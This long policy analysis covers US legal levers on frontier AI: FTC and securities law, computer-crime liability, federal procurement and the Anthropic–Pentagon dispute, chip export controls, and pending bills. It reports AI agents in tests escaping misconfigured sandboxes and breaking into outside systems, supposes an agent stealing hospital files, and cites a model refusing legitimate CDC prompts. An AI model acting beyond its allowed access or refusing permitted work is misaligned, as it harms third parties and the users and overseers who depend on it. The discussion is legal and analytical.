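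The FTC also cannot easily write a general safety rule for all developers. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, and the *Washington Post*'s editorial board accused it of becoming a "national nanny". Congress then curbed the agency's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The FTC's procedure for making rules on unfair or deceptive practices is still slower than the ordinary rulemaking procedure, so the agency mostly acts case by case, after something has gone wrong.

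In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned whether AI companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His scepticism may make him a tougher investigator, but it could also make him a poor ally for companies that want to slow down together. He is also in an odd position as both vice chair of the task force that manages the pledges and head of the agency best placed to act on a false one.

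The FTC can also use its Section 5 power against state regulation of AI. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws such as Colorado's (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Section 5 protects consumers from being misled, and whether that makes AI safer depends on which cases the agency brings.

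### What investors are entitled to know

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 brought its statements about safety under securities law. If the registration statement for such an offering contains an important falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading, buyers of those shares can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

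Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that its models' ability to act on their own could increase the potential for harm. In an amended filing of November 10, it disclosed that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based that judgment on expected future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed in current models. Because this disclosure was in a securities filing rather than a voluntary blog post, investors could sue over it if internal records showed that the company believed something different.

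Federal appeals courts have allowed investors to sue companies whose warnings described a danger as something that might happen when it already had. A developer would risk such a lawsuit if it wrote "our agents could access outside systems without permission" while hiding a serious break-in from the month before.

Listed companies must also report an important cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important. This rule may not cover a developer whose AI agent breaks into another company, because it defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems or the information on them. If a developer's agent escaped and stole files from a hospital, the hospital's systems would be in danger, not the developer's, and the developer might not have to report it under this rule.

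The bigger limitation is that securities law protects people who buy shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* reports that investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. An accident that ruined a small business might therefore not matter to them financially. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, although a misleading half-truth can.

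Securities regulators have an advantage over the FTC in that they can seek fines for a first offence. In 2024 two small investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A listed developer that told shareholders about an audit that never took place could face the same kind of case, with far more money at stake.

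### Can prosecutors treat an agent's break-in as hacking?

After the accord's signing, Trump told reporters that when people misuse frontier models, "we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Existing law is adequate for a person who uses a model as a weapon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization in various circumstances, such as when the person takes information from it. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers and copy its records has the necessary intent, just as they would with any other hacking program.

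The law is hard to apply when nobody asked for the break-in. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they would have to prove intent by the developer or its staff. In the Anthropic tests that led to break-ins, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The staff who ran the tests wanted the models to attack practice targets. They were careless if they failed to check the connection, but it is hard to call that intentional access to a stranger's computer.

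Carelessness alone does not violate the Act. One provision covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they first gained access intentionally. Prosecutors would have a better case if a developer knew its agents were getting out and repeated the test without fixing the gap. They could argue that managers deliberately avoided learning what the agents were doing, which courts can treat as knowledge. Even then, a company that had honestly tried but failed to fix the gap would have a good defence.

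Victims can also sue under the Act, but they face the same problem of intent. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid it, because the victim would only need to show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the loss. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that the break-in violated California's own computer access law and that the models' autonomy is no excuse. That law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly, so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts when a model does something its developer didn't tell it to do.

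## What can the government demand as a customer?

A federal contract makes a developer's safety promise binding, while the same promise in a press release is hard to enforce. If the developer breaks it, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times what the government lost. Officials can ask for safety terms without a new law because they already decide what to buy and on what conditions.

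They can also ask for fewer safeguards, as the Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

### How purchasing can carry safety terms

The simplest method is a clause in a single contract. An agency buying a model to look for software flaws could require the developer to share its safety test results, report any escape by its AI agents within three days, and guard the model weights against theft. A developer could meet some of these terms with a separate government version, such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security agencies. But terms about guarding weights would probably help everyone, because the same staff tend to protect all of a company's models.

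The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act also lets a president set terms for all contractors at once, if the terms promote economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a survey of executive powers written during the Biden administration, recounts how presidents have used the act to make contractors adopt anti-discrimination policies, report crimes and offer paid sick leave. But challengers won injunctions against two of Biden's rules, a vaccine-or-test mandate and a $15 minimum wage. The link to efficient purchasing would be clear for a rule about the AI that agencies buy, but weak for a rule about which models a contractor may release to the public.

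Cloud services need a security authorization under a program called FedRAMP before agencies can use them widely. In June 2025 Claude received one at the highest level for unclassified work. Reviewers check safeguards such as encryption, access controls and logging, but they don't test whether a model would help someone make a virus. Adding such a test would be efficient because many agencies can rely on one authorization.

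Grants give the government less influence over frontier developers, which get most of their money from sales and investment. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the general rules for federal awards. The Center for American Progress suggested that OMB have agencies consider AI risk when they assess applicants, as far as each grant's statute allows. That would mostly affect how universities, states and hospitals use AI.

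### What the current rules ask for

OMB's main guidance on safety is an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. For "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, agencies must test the AI beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep a person in charge. The memorandum replaced Biden's 2024 guidance but kept many of its practices. Both documents deal with harm from the government's own use of AI, so an agency could follow every step and still buy from a developer whose models keep breaking out of their test environments.

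A companion memorandum on purchasing has mostly commercial aims. Under it, agencies should avoid depending on one vendor, favor American AI, and stop vendors from training public models on the government's private data without consent.

Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. OMB issued guidance on contract terms in December. The order bears somewhat on reliability because it calls for models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. But its remedy is aimed at bias. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

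The two OMB memoranda of April 2025 exempt national security systems, where a mistake could be most dangerous. Purchases of those systems follow the military's own rules, and on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. By contrast, the June 2026 memorandum asked for "controllable" systems, though it did not settle who may limit their use.

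### The terms Anthropic refused

The military had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the relationship as good until the dispute. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

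Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

In fall 2025 the department wanted Claude on its new platform, GenAI.mil, with no limits beyond the law. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements from a data broker, and a capable model could use them to profile millions of Americans. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

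On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As worded, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

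The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On March 4, Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### The department's reasons

The department's position was that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, but a commander can't sensibly plan an operation that depends on a vendor's answer.

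Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. He took this as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software mid-mission. Press reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

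The fear of a sudden shutdown did not hold up, because Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The government then shifted to a better argument, that Anthropic could train hidden restrictions into the next version. Nobody can fully check what training has put into a frontier model, and the military can't keep using an old one forever. In a mild example of safeguards getting in the way, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix.

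But the same worry applies to every developer. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company. Anthropic's open refusal to sign showed that its values differed from the department's, but it was poor evidence that the company would secretly sabotage a product, because a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign.

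### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Similar acts, but also to "manipulate" a product |
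| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation | April 8: court refuses to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins | September 25: the department wins, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin's March order also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of the statute, which Congress wrote with hostile actors in mind, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin did not require the department to buy Claude. She sided with the government on some points,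 finding that Anthropic had not shown that Trump's directive exceeded the president's own powers, or that several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken final action to cut it off.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, it declined to intervene after weighing a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

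Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. Katsas held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, it could "manipulate" the product in a way that denied the military its use. The department gave no advance notice, but the majority found any error harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

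Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which appears in a list with "sabotage", as covering only deceptive, subversive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits. Her reading is more convincing because, on the majority's view, almost any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests could qualify as a risk, even one that everybody trusts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

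The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their views of the motive are harder to reconcile. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Lin noted that the same limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's hostility "through the press". A rejected contract term could explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain the order to boot makers. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), saying that a dissatisfied department could simply not buy the model.

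On October 13, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by mid-November. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the other case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude, but the 2018 law keeps it out of the department's systems.

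### What this means for safeguards

Agencies can use their purchasing power to demand either safer AI or fewer limits, and current law does little to favor safer AI. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. That would make it harder for the public to learn which safeguards a supplier had given up.

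The pressure could also affect training. Dropping a contract clause does not change the model, but if officials treat hidden restrictions as the danger, a developer that wants military work has a reason to train its models to refuse less. There is no public evidence that a company has done this because of the ruling, and a developer could limit the change to a separate military version. The department can fairly say that a weapon whose software refuses a lawful order is also unsafe. The dispute was partly about who decides what counts as safe, and purchasing law leaves that mostly to the buyer.

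### The proposal to exclude Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen said American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that removing the models later could take years, and they wanted the government to help build up American open models to replace them.

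The recommendation has no legal force, but Congress has passed a similar restriction before. A 2018 law bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, even in work unrelated to the contract. A comparable AI rule could make a contractor choose between its federal business and the AI tool its programmers prefer.

The safety benefit of banning contractors from using Chinese open models in federal work would depend on which danger the ban is meant to address. A contractor can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending data to China, so spying through the network is a smaller concern than with a Chinese chatbot. A hidden flaw in the model, or in the code it writes, is a better reason for caution. The ban would not address unsafe American models, and everyone outside federal work could still get the Chinese weights.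 Testing all open models contractors use, wherever they come from, would address hidden flaws more directly, but testers could still miss a well-concealed one.

### How much leverage does the money give?

Anthropic's military agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was roughly 0.7% of the company's annual revenue, which it put at about $14 billion in February 2026, based on its current pace. OpenAI had a military agreement with the same ceiling, which would be about 0.5% of its revenue if also spread over two years, since its annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Civilian sales added little at first because both companies offered their models to agencies for $1. These figures are rough because they leave out classified work and sales through contractors such as Palantir, and because commercial revenue was growing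 quickly.

Money on this scale can persuade a developer to accept terms it can meet at little expense, such as sharing test results it already has, but not to delay a model for long. If holding back a new model for a few months cost Anthropic 5% of a year's revenue, the loss would be $700 million, seven times the most it could earn from the agreement in a year. The February dispute is consistent with this, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but refused to give up the two it considered essential.

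The government has far more leverage through its other suppliers. Federal contractors employ about one in five American workers, according to the Center for American Progress, and many of these contractors buy AI. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of its own agreement with the government. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

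Anthropic stood to benefit from a high estimate of the loss, and nobody saw the full effect because of the March 26 injunction. The company still went public in November at a valuation far above a trillion dollars, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling against it was in force. Much of the threatened loss also depended on Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin held unlawful. A future administration that used contractors' purchases to demand stronger safeguards would face the same legal problem, unless it limited the demand to federal work or Congress passed a law like the one on Huawei.

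## Do chip and cloud controls aimed at China serve safety?

The Commerce Department had used export controls to keep advanced chips out of China for more than three years before it used them on Anthropic's models. Training and running a frontier model takes thousands of chips. American companies design the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machines TSMC needs. So the United States and a few allies can restrict the hardware far more easily than ideas or data.

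### How the controls work

BIS first calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The main threshold is 4,800, and Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. A second test measures performance per unit of chip area, so that a company can't escape the rule by selling many small chips instead of one large one.

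BIS then looks at the destination. It puts China in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and an exporter needs a licence to send China a chip above the threshold. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS turns down nearly every application, while "case-by-case review" gives the exporter a real chance of approval. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

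When the threshold is fixed, chip designers know exactly what they may sell. Nvidia built its H20 chip to fall just below the limits (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

### From the first controls to the H200

The controls date from October 2022, and the Biden administration kept expanding them. Its last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system and placed controls on some model weights. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. The removed parts included the control list's category for AI model weights, which might have given BIS a published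 basis for controls like those it had imposed on Anthropic by private letter.

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it said it would also permit sales of the much more powerful H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into building its own.

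A January 2026 rule set the terms for exporting the H200 and AMD's chip to China. BIS would review applications case by case, exporters had to certify that their customers screened out the Chinese military, and shipments of each chip could not exceed 50% of its US sales. The Treasury would collect a 25% tariff. Khawam reports that the cap still allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Critics doubted that anyone could check the certifications once the chips were in China.

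Nvidia received licences in May, but H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Chinese government had told its technology companies to pause their orders, so for part of 2026 it was limiting China's supply of American chips more than the US government was.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

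A Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting one in a data center in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on November 19, 2026 to close this gap. Oddly, the agency's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It took effect immediately, with public comments due by January 19, 2027.

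Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, with linked data centers counted as one.

If an operator in Norway bought 10,000 H200s for European customers and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing, it would need a licence for the new use, even though the chips would not move. If the Beijing company instead rented 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites, it would stay under the threshold at each one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could serve many users.

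The rule also requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. It makes an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

BIS has mostly avoided the legal problem it faced with Fable 5, because the licence requirement applies to the chips and not to the customer's remote use of them. The requirement is weakest for data centers that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. They must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". In some of these cases nobody will be shipping or transferring anything, so BIS's main leverage is the operator's need for more chips later.

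### Smuggling and the Nvidia hearings

A licence requirement does little if buyers lie about where the chips are going. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators are looking into whether companies illegally rerouted chips to China, and that the Commerce Department has placed restrictions on seven Asian firms.

Much of the attention has focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips.

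Huang conceded to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He said he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so, and that he had never given the executive confidential information.

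The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

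Huang's admission shows that smuggling happens but not how many chips are involved, and Congress needs that number to judge the controls. A few thousand smuggled chips would help a Chinese laboratory without closing the gap with the largest American data centers, while a few hundred thousand would undo much of the policy.

### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorization bill every year, so members try to attach measures that might not pass alone. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Three chip measures entered the package from the Senate side. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own versions of them by large margins. American Compass, a conservative think tank, and other groups urged House leaders to accept the measures in the final bill.

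| Measure | House committee version | Senate version | Reported deal, December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (House committee vote 42–2) | Bans sales to China of chips above the H200; gives Congress 30 days to block H200-class sales; cancels existing licences | Bans the most advanced chips for 18 months; Commerce must certify to Congress that sales of lesser chips are safe in several respects | 18-month ban; 30-day window for Congress; limits on remote access |
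| Chip Security Act (42–0) | Requires technology to verify a chip's location | Similar, and exporters must report diversion or tampering | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act (36–8) | Presses allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | A stronger version | Allies get 150 days; companies need US permission to service restricted machines in China |

The Senate column on OVERWATCH follows the summary by the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). An earlier draft had a two-year ban, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks reposted. The last column comes from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Tim Scott's approval. Politico called his endorsement significant,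 according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text was still unpublished on December 4.

A similar measure failed at this stage a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, passed the Senate but was missing from the House bill, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Negotiators dropped it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The prospects look better this time. Before news of Scott's approval had spread, the head of an advocacy group said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

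The 18-month ban would matter more than the 30-day window because, after the reversals of 2025, it would bar the president by statute from approving the most advanced chips as part of a trade deal. The window is modeled on the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval. None has blocked a sale, because a president can veto the resolution. The window would still force officials to defend each chip sale in public.

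### Keeping dangerous AI from rivals

Supporters of chip controls make three separate arguments about safety. They say the controls keep dangerous capabilities from rivals, give American developers time to be careful, and could one day help countries check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

The evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips is strong. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. By Khawam's figures, Chinese factories were expected to make the equivalent of roughly 450,000 H200s in 2026, while Chinese companies wanted millions of chips. In January, Alibaba's top AI scientist also blamed the shortage of computing power when he put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most.

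Even so, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, from under 2% of traffic to about 61% of usage among its top models. That rise reflects price more than ability, since many customers choose a cheap model that is good enough. And a narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them.

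Distillation gives Chinese companies a way around the chip shortage, and Anthropic has often accused DeepSeek and others of using it on its models. If Chinese companies rely on it heavily, American developers could do more to protect their lead by spotting suspicious accounts than BIS can by restricting chips. The controls may also encourage distillation, because a laboratory that lacks the chips to run thousands of experiments has more reason to copy someone else's results.

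The controls more plausibly limit how widely a rival can use a dangerous model. A military would need far more chips to run 10,000 hacking agents at once than to run ten. The controls therefore give some protection against a hostile state, but little against criminals, who could download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on rented American hardware.

### Gaining time for caution

A developer with a secure lead over its rivals can delay a launch to test a model without being overtaken. Chip controls could lengthen that lead, because a rival with fewer chips needs longer to train each new model. The extra time would improve safety if American developers used it for testing.

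American developers have hardly needed their lead over Chinese competitors so far. The government's voluntary framework asks for up to 30 days with a new model, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, both well within a lead of several months. A developer that wants to wait longer also has to worry about its American competitors. If OpenAI held back a model for three months, Google or Anthropic could win its customers long before Moonshot did, and chip controls on China do nothing about that. An agreement among the American companies would address the problem, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect one from antitrust suits.

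Supporters can reply that a lead is worth building now because the right time for a long pause may be later, when models are more dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for the controls, but the benefit would depend on a decision to use the lead for a pause, which nobody has yet made.

### Checking a future agreement

If countries ever agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want to know where the others kept their chips. The Chip Security Act would help build the technology for this. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least about 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. If the owner said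 the chip was in Malaysia, a reply that slow would be a reason to send an inspector, though a poor connection could also cause the delay.

Nvidia has started to build something similar. It announced on November 30 that certain cloud customers outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track its chips for government audits.

Besides locating chips, inspectors verifying an agreement would need to tell whether 50,000 of them were training a new model or answering ordinary questions, and the bill doesn't address that. It also applies only to exported chips, while China would presumably want to check the ones in Texas as well. Trackers on American chips would be useless for chips that Huawei makes, so the more the controls push China toward its own hardware, the less of its computing power the trackers would cover. Sacks's policy of selling to China would be better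 on this one point, although Chinese buyers might refuse to accept trackers.

### Lost sales, self-reliance and the missing duty at home

Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, though it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the MATCH Act could hurt it. A trade group that includes Nvidia, OpenAI and Google warned Congress that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology would do harm. These costs fall on the companies and their shareholders, and they affect safety mainly if foreign customers respond by switching to less careful suppliers.

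The effect on Chinese self-reliance is harder to measure. Sacks argued that strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain market share, but Khawam reported in March 2026 that Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's in performance and production scale. Graylin and Rosenwasser blame American restrictions for pushing China to build a cheaper, independent industry. But Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to sell them, which suggests it would have pursued independence anyway. Some analysts saw the refusal as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but the offer of more sales did not stop China from investing in its own.

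Another objection is that chip controls draw attention away from how people use AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain, and recommends securing the cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools around deployed models. The comparison works well for models that anyone can download, but less well for chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

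The larger gap is at home, because chip controls place no duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others) on American developers. The controls have won support from both parties, which domestic safety rules have not. A data center operator now needs a licence to rent 800 H200s to a company in Beijing, while an American developer can train a frontier model on 100,000 of the same chips in Texas without one, and BIS won't ask how it plans to contain the model.

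## What would the bills before Congress do?

Congress could impose the safety duties on American developers that chip controls leave out. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Of the proposals made by early December, three went furthest. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2 (Targeted News Service). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

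None of these bills has passed. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, as this one does on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

The three bills share a basic design, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter *Transformer*. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would let states keep stronger laws. They differ on who should do the testing and whether a developer must wait for permission.

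### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

FRONTIER began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft would have written CAISI into law and had it develop voluntary security standards (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

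Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill with four cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). This version would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

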